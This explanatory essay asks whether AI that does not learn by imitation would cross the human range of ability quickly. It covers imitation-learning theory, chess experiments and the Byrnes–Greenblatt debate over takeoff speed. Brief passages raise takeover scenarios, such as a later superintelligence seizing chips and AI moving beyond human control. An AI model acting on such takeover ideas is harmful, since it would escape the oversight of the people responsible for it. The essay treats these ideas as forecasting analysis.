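# Is human-level ability a long plateau for AI that does not learn by imitation?

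## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system can reach the level of an average professional by copying professionals or by learning without copying anyone. Suppose a program learns to route delivery vans by trying routes in a simulation and keeping whatever saves time, without ever seeing a dispatcher's work. After some months, its routes are as good as the average professional dispatcher's. Will it take another week of practice or another ten years of research to beat every dispatcher alive?

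If engineers had trained the program on dispatchers' records, they would have an obvious reason to expect its progress to slow near human level, since the examples are only as good as the people who made them. That reason doesn't apply to a program that copies nobody. Some researchers conclude that such a program would improve through the human range without slowing, because nothing about that range is special for a machine. Others think the gap between an ordinary performer and the best one is so wide that any method would take a long time to cross it. The disagreement bears on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

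### Ways of learning

*Imitation learning* means training a system to produce what a demonstrator, usually a human, would produce in the same situation. To teach a car to steer this way, engineers record what human drivers saw and how far they turned the wheel, then adjust the program until its turns match theirs. They score the program only on how closely it matches the drivers, not on whether the drivers steered well.

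*Predictive learning* means learning to expect what will happen or be said, without coming to do or say it as a result. A goalkeeper who has watched a striker take two hundred penalties may know which corner the ball will go to but still be unable to take a penalty like the striker's.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error, and actions that earn a higher score become more likely. A simulated robot that gets a point for every metre it covers flails at first. Some of its movements carry it forward, and these become more frequent until it walks, even though it had no walker to copy. The score replaces the demonstrator in the steering example, so the method needs a task for which somebody can define a score.

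*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games. It began with random moves, and the result of each game served as the score. Because its opponent was always a copy of itself, the opponent improved as fast as the program did.

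A *base model* is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it estimates which word comes next. To generate text, software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the passage, and repeats. The prediction of what a person would write thus becomes what the model writes, so training it to predict also makes it an imitator. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive, Steven Byrnes (2025) contrasts this with how people learn from one another. Someone who hears a remark he doesn't understand will notice his confusion and say "huh?", and won't usually start repeating the remark whenever the same situation comes up.

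Most real systems mix these methods. Trial and error from a random start wastes a lot of computation because early attempts at a hard task, such as typing random characters to produce a proof, almost never succeed. Human examples are plentiful, and imitating them takes less computation and gets the system to a point where some of its attempts succeed. Scores can then guide further training. Developers of current language models therefore train a base model on human text first, then have it attempt many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and reinforce the correct attempts. The original AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, also started by imitating human games. The term *non-imitation method* covers any method whose main training signal is something other than matching human output, so whether a method qualifies is a matter of degree. AlphaZero's training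 clearly qualifies, but it is disputed whether a language model's training does after a long course of scored attempts.

### The human range and the length of a crossing

The *human range* is the span of ability at a task from an ordinary or beginning human to the best human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, questions the common assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, along a single line. If that assumption fails, we can't conclude anything from a system's excellent IQ test results about what it can do elsewhere, and a machine may outperform the best human at one task while losing to a child at another. It would then have a separate human range to cross for each task, with no single date on which it crosses the human range as a whole.

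The lower end of the range also needs a careful definition. The average dispatcher is far better at routing vans than a person who has never tried it, so the program in the opening example was already well above beginner level when timing began. A forecast that starts from the average professional will give a shorter time than one that starts from a beginner, even if the two forecasters agree about everything else.

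A *plateau* is a long stay within this range, measured in years, research effort or computing. The term covers both a halt and a slow crossing. Some of the arguments about imitation imply something like a halt, where more practice and bigger computers bring no improvement until someone changes the method. In a slow crossing, each addition of effort brings some improvement, but the range is so wide that crossing it takes many additions. Over a year or two, the two can look much the same. One way to tell them apart is to give the same method ten times the computation and see whether its performance improves.

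The distinction determines which programs an argument applies to. Byrnes writes that imitation of human text has a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. That ceiling does not limit the van-routing program, which does not learn by imitation. But if the range of human ability is wide, the van-routing program has to cross it like any other program.

How long is long? Four yardsticks are in use, and people who argue about takeoff often switch between them without notice.

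- Calendar years, from the first program at the bottom of the range to the first one at the top. This can differ wildly from the running time of any one program, since a field may labour for decades to find a method that then makes the whole climb in days.
- Person-years of research: ten people working for three years make thirty.
- Training computation, usually in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Forecasters often prefer *effective compute*, which also counts better algorithms, so that a method twice as efficient counts as twice the computation.
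- *Standard deviations* (SD), a unit of spread, which here gives how far a performer stands from the average in a stated human population.

Only the SD in this list measures distance; years, researchers and computation are resources used to cover it. Speed is distance divided by resources used, for instance SDs gained per order of magnitude of computation.

If skill follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the average outperforms about 84 per cent of the population, and someone 2 SD above it outperforms about 98 per cent. About one person in 740 is more than 3 SD above the average, and about one in 300,000 is more than 4.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this scale to Go in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He supposes a population of 100,000 to a million players and places a skilled player about 2 SD above the median and the best player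 about 4.5. These figures depend on the population chosen. Among a thousand professionals, the best would be only about 3 SD above the average professional. Greenblatt also extends the scale past all living players and places "strongly superhuman" Go at 7.5 SD. No human population contains anyone at that level, so the figure is an extrapolation from the curve.

For games there is a second measure of distance. An *Elo rating*, which takes its name from the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, is a score for players, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the usual chess version, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's can expect a share of the points equal to

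1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

with a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent. Only differences carry meaning; the zero is arbitrary. Unlike the SD scale, Elo needs no assumption about a bell curve to go beyond the human champion, because programs can play one another and earn ratings from the results. But equal gaps in Elo stand for equal odds of winning, and nothing guarantees that they take equal effort to close. A keen novice may gain 200 points in a winter, and a grandmaster may spend a career failing to gain the last 200.

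An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two laboratories each have a program that plays a card game at the average human level, and each wants to beat the champion, who is 4.5 SD better. At the first, a single engineer takes a known method, rents a thousand times as much computation, and succeeds in six months. The second cannot afford more machines, so its fifty researchers spend eight years finding an algorithm that is a thousand times as efficient. The second laboratory took 16 times as long and used 800 times as much research effort, 400 person-years against half of one. Yet both programs improved by 4.5 SD while effective compute grew by three orders of magnitude, a rate of 1.5 SD per order of magnitude. Someone who knew only that rate could not have predicted whether beating the champion would take six months or eight years. They would also need to know how hard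 it is to get the next factor of ten in effective compute, which is easy when a training run fits on a few machines and hard when it already fills the largest data centres.

### Where the expectation of a fast crossing comes from

Much of the expectation that AI will quickly cross the human range goes back to a graph that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He used it in lectures on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI able to improve AI would rapidly surpass human ability. He first drew the scale of intelligence as people see it in daily life, a horizontal line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Then he drew the scale he thought relevant to AI, where the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left, with Einstein next to the village idiot, and the line continues to the right beyond any human.

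Yudkowsky argued from anatomy that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is small. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic adjustments, but among possible brain designs the two men's brains are very similar, and both are very different from a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky contrasted his drawing with a scale that some academics seemed to have in mind, on which the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and Einstein are evenly spaced. He also reported that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

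The drawing has no dates and no unit on its axis, so forecasting speed from it requires an assumption about the pace of research. If research moves machines along the line at a roughly steady pace and they take decades to reach the village idiot, they will reach Einstein very soon after. This doesn't follow if progress slows between the two, or if a unit that tracks performance would put them far apart. Whether the drawing spaces people correctly is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky himself conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance.

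The argument returned the same year, this time explicitly about methods that do not imitate. Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, a research organisation, expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered method resembling the human brain's learning algorithm, rather than from language models. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, describes this method as a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. Byrnes guesses that once the method does anything impressive on the way to general AI, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would get all the way to superintelligence, because, he thinks, a system that had to reach human understanding unaided can keep improving. Greenblatt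 answered that even a very different method would need a fair amount of time to get through the human range, and would probably first become useful in an inefficient version on a very large cluster of computers. Another commenter agreed that there are reasons for imitation to stall near human level that would not apply to a pure non-imitation method, but added that the human range may just be large, whatever the method.

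The two sides measure somewhat different things. Byrnes counts researchers and calendar time, and his endpoint is superintelligence, well beyond the best human at any one task. Greenblatt's objections mostly concern computation and algorithmic efficiency. Like the two laboratories, they disagree partly about how much AI has to improve and partly about the resources that improvement requires.

### What hangs on the answer

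For people outside the field, calendar time is the measure that matters, because it determines how long society would live with AI that is useful but not yet beyond human control. If AI passed through the human range slowly, companies would put such systems to work, and governments would see accidents while they were still small. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a transition of this kind, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Byrnes instead expects the new method to go from obscurity to superintelligence before anyone has properly put it on the market, so he thinks researchers must have their safety techniques and test procedures ready while the method still looks irrelevant. He thinks a leading group that deliberately held back could gain months, but hardly years.

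Byrnes also doubts that a plateau would remove the danger. Even if mediocre general AI spread around the world for five years, he writes, a later superintelligence would still find chips it could seize and opportunities that the weaker systems had been unable to exploit. He may well be right about the end of the plateau, but he leaves out what people could do during it. Byrnes himself complains that a sudden takeoff would give researchers very little chance to experiment on anything resembling the dangerous system. Five years of general AI at an ordinary human level, running on the same kind of algorithm as its successor, would give them that chance.

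## Why imitation slows near the level of its examples

The "natural ceiling" that Byrnes sees over imitation follows from how developers score an imitator during training. An imitator assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as a steering angle, a chess move or a word. Training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did. The usual score, where lower is better, is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the demonstrator's choice, averaged over all examples.

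### What the training score rewards

For a single situation, let *p*(*y*) be the share of demonstrators who choose action *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the imitator gives to it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*),

where H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) and KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)].

The entropy H(*p*) measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*p*‖*q*) measures how far the imitator's probabilities are from theirs. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the imitator takes each action, including mistakes, exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

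Suppose that in some chess position 60 per cent of players choose the best move and 40 per cent choose a blunder. An imitator that gives the two moves those same probabilities has a loss of 0.97 bits (using logarithms to base 2), which is the entropy of the players' choices. An imitator that plays the best move 90 per cent of the time is the better player, yet its loss is 1.42 bits. One that never blunders has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a move that 40 per cent of players choose. Further training would push both of these better players back towards blundering 40 per cent of the time.

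The argument holds whether or not the demonstrator is human. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses the same identity for a chess network that copies the choices of a much stronger program. The ceiling is at the demonstrator's level. For most AI, that is the human level, because people wrote most of the text it learns from.

Early in training the divergence is large, and almost any reduction in it makes the imitator more competent. As it shrinks, more data and bigger computers have less of it left to remove, and performance levels off. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an imitator with unlimited data and the capacity to represent any function cannot earn a higher expected reward than the best expert it imitates, if each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A perfect imitator's probabilities are then the average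 of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

An imitator's level need not be the average of everyone in its examples. Game records often list the players' ratings, so an imitator trained on them can play like a strong player when the record it is given lists a high rating. Human text also includes the work of both outstanding and ordinary people, with many clues about which is which. The limit on a perfect imitator of text would therefore be close to the top of the human range, at least on tasks where the best people have left enough examples.

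### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Real imitators are imperfect, and they may never match the expert however long they train. Theorists often assume "expert realizability", meaning that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's choices in every situation. According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), this assumption often fails in practice, for instance because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver.

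Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that small mismatches matter more on long tasks. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert encounters, the chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is at most *t*ε. After an error, it may face a situation that appears in none of the expert's records, such as a car at an unusual angle to the road, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on. Over *T* steps, the expected number of extra mistakes can therefore reach the order of *T*²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and 1,000 in a task of 1,000 steps. If the errors did not compound, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

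Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that for some problems the damage really does grow with the square. They also offer a remedy. The imitator drives, an expert says what she would have done in each situation it got itself into, and the developers add her answers to the examples and train again. If the expert can usually recover from a slip within a few steps, the extra cost then grows only in proportion to *T*. The authors used the method to teach a program to steer in a racing game and another to play *Super Mario Bros.*

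An imitator's errors compound, so it performs worse than the people it copies, and the gap widens on longer tasks. A system could therefore match people at jobs that take minutes and fall well short at jobs that take weeks. Having an expert correct the errors helps, but it doesn't let the imitator surpass the expert, because every correction comes from the expert.

### Kosoy's imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on learning theory, based a forecast on a related idea, which she called an "imitation plateau". Some learning algorithms perform well only when what they have to learn is realizable, meaning that some setting of the algorithm reproduces it. The world is far too complicated for that. A single human mind is much smaller, and with enough computing power an algorithm might be able to represent one, or at least a good enough approximation. The algorithm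 could then learn to imitate a person, and the imitation could reason about a world that the algorithm could not have learned directly.

If so, AI close to human level could arrive while its developers still lack some of the ideas that general intelligence requires. Companies would automate work at full pace, but scaling up the imitators would not easily make them superhuman. This period would end when somebody, perhaps with help from AI systems doing research, found the missing ideas. Kosoy thought that a fast takeoff might follow. Much like Byrnes, she forecast a plateau for imitation and possibly rapid progress for whatever replaces it.

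A commenter replied that the plateau would be short. Human writing leaves out most slow, deliberate thinking, but imitators near human level could write it out and work in large teams. This would produce better training examples for the next imitator. They could also run faster than people. Judging by the cost of running GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, the commenter thought there was already enough computing power to speed up technological progress this way. On this view, the length of the plateau depends on how much spare computing power there is, regardless of which ingredients the imitators lack.

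Kosoy doubted the step in which a new imitator learns from the team. A team is more complicated than a person, so the imitator's hypotheses may no longer include an accurate model of it. Developers could enlarge the imitator, but she thought this would help no more than running the old one faster. She also argued that an imitator cannot distinguish the features of a train of thought that advanced the goal from those that are only wording, so it has to reproduce both, which may be much harder than achieving the goal. She agreed that the plateau could be rather short and that spare computing power was the major factor. But she argued that the amount of spare power depends on which ingredients are missing. Imitators might need years to speed up research, even when running on computers that could take a complete general intelligence straight to superintelligence. Data might also be scarce, because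 competent AI researchers are much rarer than people in general, and the number of examples needed may grow with the length of coherent thought to be imitated.

Her point about wording follows from the loss, which penalises an unexpected synonym in the same way as an unexpected step in a proof. Developers can get round this by keeping only the trains of thought that reached a correct answer. But selecting by correctness is a form of scoring, which moves the method some way from imitation towards reinforcement learning. The commenter may have been right that near-human imitators would not stay near human level for long, but the most obvious way for them to surpass it is through training that is not purely imitation.

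### Ways past the demonstrators

Kosoy acknowledged that imitators could be superhuman in some respects, and speed is the most obvious one. A program that drafts a contract in ten seconds may be much faster than an average lawyer but no better at drafting. Its owner can still generate a hundred drafts and keep the best, if someone can identify it.

Imitators can also beat their demonstrators by averaging out errors. Suppose that, in any position, each chess player in a large group finds the best move 60 per cent of the time and plays each of ten other moves 4 per cent of the time. An imitator that draws its moves from these probabilities also finds the best move 60 per cent of the time. But if its developers have it always play its most probable move, it finds the best move nearly 100 per cent of the time, missing it only where its learned probabilities are badly off.

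Developers can also go part of the way by lowering the *temperature*, which exaggerates the differences between the probabilities before the program draws from them. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the best move from 60 to 96 per cent. The lower the temperature, the closer the program gets to always playing the most probable move, which has the same effect as letting the players vote.

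The gain disappears if the players share their errors. Suppose that all of them find the best move in 60 per cent of positions, and all of them make the same tempting but mistaken capture in the other 40 per cent. Each player's success rate is still 60 per cent. But the capture is now the most probable move in those difficult positions, so the imitator scores 60 per cent at any temperature.

Many people together can also know more than any one of them does. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places so that the language models could not have seen them before. They trained a model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about their beliefs. Each expert held some true beliefs and some false ones.

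- When each of 100 experts was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, with independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero.
- In another test each expert was right about only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote more often about the subjects he knew. With enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy. This works even if everybody else shares a misconception, as long as the people who hold it mostly keep quiet about the subject.
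- Some questions required two facts that no single expert held together. The model got 34 per cent of these right, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule, and over 60 per cent when it could write down the intermediate step.

The combined answers are the only ones in the study that no single expert could have given, and they were the hardest to get. Even they follow directly from facts that some expert had written down. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", so the study doesn't show an imitator learning a skill absent from its examples. A model with this kind of breadth can outscore any one person on a general examination without exceeding the best specialist in any subject.

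### Two chess experiments

Chess gives these effects a measurable size, thanks to two experiments from 2024 that are small by current standards.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a program could outplay everyone it had learned from. They took about a billion human games from Lichess, a free chess site, and trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character of the game record. Three networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. (Lichess uses Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo, and starts new players at 1500.) None of the networks was given a board, the rules or any reward. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at three weakened settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move five times in a row.

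At a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, no network played better than its examples. Near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both rose to about 1500. For the 1000 network, that is a lead of 500 points over the best players in its training set, which by the Elo formula means an expected score of about 95 per cent against them. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to make a losing mistake. The 1000 network became more reliable but still did not play well. It chose Stockfish's top move in 23 per cent of positions at temperature 1 and in 30 per cent near zero.

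The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random slips. They also found that stronger players' choices varied less in common positions, which leaves less variation to average out. Their explanation is reasonable, though three networks are a small sample. It could also be that a small network playing without sight of the board may reach only about 1500, whatever it learns from. Either way, the gain took the program from weak play to middling play, far from the upper end of the human range. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

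In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish, at full strength, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations. Networks of up to 270 million parameters learned to predict the evaluations, then played the move they predicted to be best, without looking ahead.

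The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, although its training positions came mostly from amateur games. The players supplied only the positions, and the network learned from the teacher's evaluations of them. In a tournament among programs, the same network rated 2299 and its teacher 2711, which gives the network an expected score of less than 9 per cent against its teacher. Larger networks did better, with ratings of 2025 for 9 million parameters, 2259 for 136 million and 2299 for 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether still larger networks would close the gap, and they thought the method "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the teacher.

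Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for programs of this kind because their ratings against humans come from online games, where ratings run well above those from over-the-board play, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The student and teacher can still be compared directly, since both played in the same tournament.

That tournament also measured how much extra thinking time helps. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by self-play, rated 2292 when it played the move its network ranked first and 2858 when it searched ahead. According to *CHSM8* (2026), Schultz and colleagues in 2025 trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on several board games. It reached grandmaster level in chess by searching, either with a separate search program or by writing out the search itself. Search works so well in chess partly because the rules determine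 exactly what follows from each move and who has won, which is true of few tasks outside games.

### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky gave another argument against this ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagined a list on the internet in which each row gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can easily write such a row by picking two primes and multiplying them, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring the product, which nobody can do for large primes. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, while a predictor has to work it out. A predictor may therefore need to be more intelligent than the people whose text it predicts.

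This is correct, but the ceiling is strict only where the imitator and its demonstrators work from the same information. In the loss equation, *p* is the distribution of the next word given what the predictor has seen so far. If the writer knew something the predictor has not yet seen, matching *p* takes more skill than the writer had. For example, a perfect predictor of the prime list, given a new product, would write down its factors and beat every human at factoring.

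Training may not produce such a predictor. The equation shows what would achieve the lowest loss, not what a network can learn, and Yudkowsky himself thought it obvious that GPT models would not factor large numbers. A few such rows among trillions of words barely affect the loss, and a network that has learned part of a factoring method may predict no better than one that has learned none of it.

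A model's skill at prediction may also never appear in what it writes. To predict that a novice chess player will overlook a fork, a model may have to detect the fork itself. But when asked to continue the novice's game, it will write the novice's blunder, because that is the most likely continuation. The extra skill is useful only if developers can draw it out with a different prompt or a different kind of training. If they can, a long period of imitation may have prepared the model to improve quickly. This argument does not show how much hidden skill there is.

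### How firm the limit is

A perfect imitator that sees what its demonstrators saw and draws its actions from the learned probabilities provably does no better than they do on average. Real imitators can exceed this limit in several ways, so there is little support for a forecast that they will stop exactly at human level. They can be more reliable than their examples, by averaging out individual errors, as well as broader than any one person and much faster. But averaging doesn't help where the demonstrators make the same errors, and an expert community's unsolved problems are by definition ones that voting among its members doesn't solve. To go far beyond the best demonstrators on a single hard task, an imitator needs something else, such as search with a reliable check or a score of its own to improve.

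Training a strong imitator further on a score does not guarantee a large improvement either. Miłosz and colleagues took the strongest chess network that plays without search, which had learned by copying the search results of a self-play program, and trained it further through self-play for about two thousand steps. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. In the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the right move second or third before the extra training. It did not learn to solve puzzles where it had given the right move less than about a 5 per cent chance. The run was short, and the network already played far better than most humans when it began, but the result suggests that a system that starts from imitation can keep the blind spots of its examples for some time after the copying has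 stopped.

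## Would a method without imitation pass through quickly?

An AI that doesn't learn by imitation doesn't inherit blind spots from demonstrators. That removes one reason to expect slow progress near human level, but it isn't enough to expect fast progress. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues for fast progress, starting from the human brain and ending with an estimate of how much research would separate an impressive new method from superintelligence.

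### Byrnes's argument

People can do things that Byrnes thinks language models never will, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without outside help, so some learning algorithm must be capable of it. He thinks the main part of that algorithm is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In his view, the whole cortex starts out random and learns from experience, using more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units with some six layers each.

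Byrnes also argues that the algorithm has to be fairly simple, because its design fits into the genome. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body too, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but these contradict one another, and the simulations based on them can do very little.

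He guesses that someone who found the core could train a human-level system from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 operations if GPT-4 is the reference.

A small, efficient algorithm could still spend a long time in the human range. To show that this one wouldn't, Byrnes turns to the point at which a new method first becomes useful. Language models became useful early because imitation gave them human knowledge ready-made. A brain-like learner would have to work its way up to language and human concepts, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with no grammatical language to copy. Until then, it would do nothing that a language model couldn't do better and more cheaply, so it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes starts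 counting only when the new method does something impressive that language models can't, for instance in AI research or in a large new market. He can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't already have stopped the method short of this point. His comparison is AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and then, he says, very little to make far better than any human. (Greenblatt disputes how little computation that last stretch took.)

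Byrnes also sees plenty of room for AI to improve beyond human level. Developers could give the system more neurons than a brain has, run it faster, and make it care more about ideas than about gossip and status. They could also copy it, have the copies work on different things, and merge what they learned. Greenblatt agrees with this part.

However, an AI with a poor learning algorithm might need these advantages just to reach human level. If it already ran on a great many fast machines, it would have little to gain from more of them. Byrnes, who associates this objection with Christiano, replies that AI would then have to be missing some ingredient that it doesn't need to do impressive things, but without which it would fall short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He doesn't see what that ingredient could be. If researchers did get stuck, they could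 turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which he expects to become useful quickly once people understand the outline. But his failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one, particularly in an algorithm that nobody has seen.

From all this he arrives at 0 to 30 person-years of research for the gap. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research, and which he reads as putting the same gap at millions of person-years. Even one million is more than 30,000 times his upper figure, and would occupy 10,000 human researchers for a century. Yet Kokotajlo and his colleagues also expect the world to change radically within months. Byrnes explains how both can be true with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

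rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI systems do so much of the research that the effort rises even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right method, so a small team's effort would be enough. If AI systems turned out to be mediocre researchers, passing through human level would take far longer in the *AI 2027* scenario but hardly any longer in Byrnes's.

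One commenter complained that the controversial parts of the essay rest on little more than Byrnes's intuition. Greenblatt granted that Byrnes might be holding back some of his reasons because publishing them could help someone build the system he fears. That would be a decent motive, but readers still can't check the estimate.

### Weaker and costlier versions first

Greenblatt's main objection is that a new method would first be useful in an inefficient version run on a very large cluster. He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the early version with language models, which would add to progress already under way. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, though he lists a few that people could have had much earlier, such as wheeled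 suitcases.

Greenblatt also suggests that the wasteful version could be the bottleneck Byrnes couldn't find. To match top experts, the new method might at first need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, though it might already beat them at some specific tasks. Researchers would then need time to find improvements to close the gap, and the supply of chips could limit them in the meantime.

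A thousandfold gain in training efficiency would take between five and seven years at the rates estimated for language models. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three such estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold gain each year, and a study of model prices put it at about threefold. Greenblatt's forecast for takeoff is mostly shorter, from six months to a few years with some chance of about a decade, but he expects AI systems to be doing much of the research by then.

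A commenter who had long worked in a laboratory that models the cortex shared Greenblatt's doubts about efficiency. Engineers have adapted language models to the computers they run on, but the cortex evolved in living tissue, where neurons work with nearby signals. A copy of the cortical algorithm might therefore run rather badly on existing chips for a long time.

Byrnes accepts that inefficient versions come first, but he places them earlier, when the method is still at the toy stage. He says people are already trying to make small brain-like models run efficiently on ordinary chips, and will have been doing so for a long time before the models can do anything important. He doubts that anyone would accept a year-long training run if a few months' work could make it much shorter. On this view, the method would already include most of the easy efficiency improvements by the time it overtakes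 language models.

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran small experiments with and without the period's key innovations and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Together these explain less than a hundredfold gain, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by their research group, MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the decade's gains to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation.

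Gains of that sort are hard to see in a toy model, so researchers who tuned a new method at small scale could easily miss the changes that matter most at large scale and have to find them later, in costly runs. If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, even full-scale runs would be small, and this difficulty would mostly disappear. His answer to Greenblatt therefore depends on his guess about how much computation is needed.

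Greenblatt also denies that a simple core means quick progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years of research to develop. The brain seems far more complex to him than a language model. Byrnes thinks people tend to overstate the brain's complexity. Greenblatt replies that the brain would probably perform much worse if it were simplified to the complexity of a language model's core algorithm.

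Even if Byrnes is right that the algorithm is simple, a short algorithm can take decades to find. He acknowledges this, comparing the search to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that may have an elegant proof. Byrnes and Greenblatt thus both expect many years of work. Byrnes puts nearly all of those years before the method does anything impressive, and he includes the decades that researchers have already spent on the cortex. The history of language models fits both views. The models were useful while still far from superintelligence, as Greenblatt would expect of any method, but Byrnes attributes this to imitation.

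### Evolution and the twenty innovations

The commenter who thought the human range might be large also gave a reason to expect much of the work to come late. Evolution searches locally, so a change spreads if it helps the animals that have it now, regardless of how useful it might become after many more changes. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in about one step.

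The commenter used 20 innovations as an illustration. The genome has room for that many, and the structure of the cortex seems complex enough for at least six. Researchers who had found a few of them might have a rudimentary general AI, perhaps one that is enormously expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person. Finding the rest would then take a lot more work. The commenter noted that Byrnes had given reasons to expect much work before the first impressive system, but asked why there should be so little after it.

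The evolutionary record supports only a weaker claim, that there was one sequence of changes in which each step helped. The steps need not have helped equally, and the commenter acknowledged that a single innovation might account for most of the total value. Language models seem to have developed unevenly in this way, since most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains. If brains did too, a new method could improve slowly for years and then suddenly, when somebody found the innovation that provides most of the gain.

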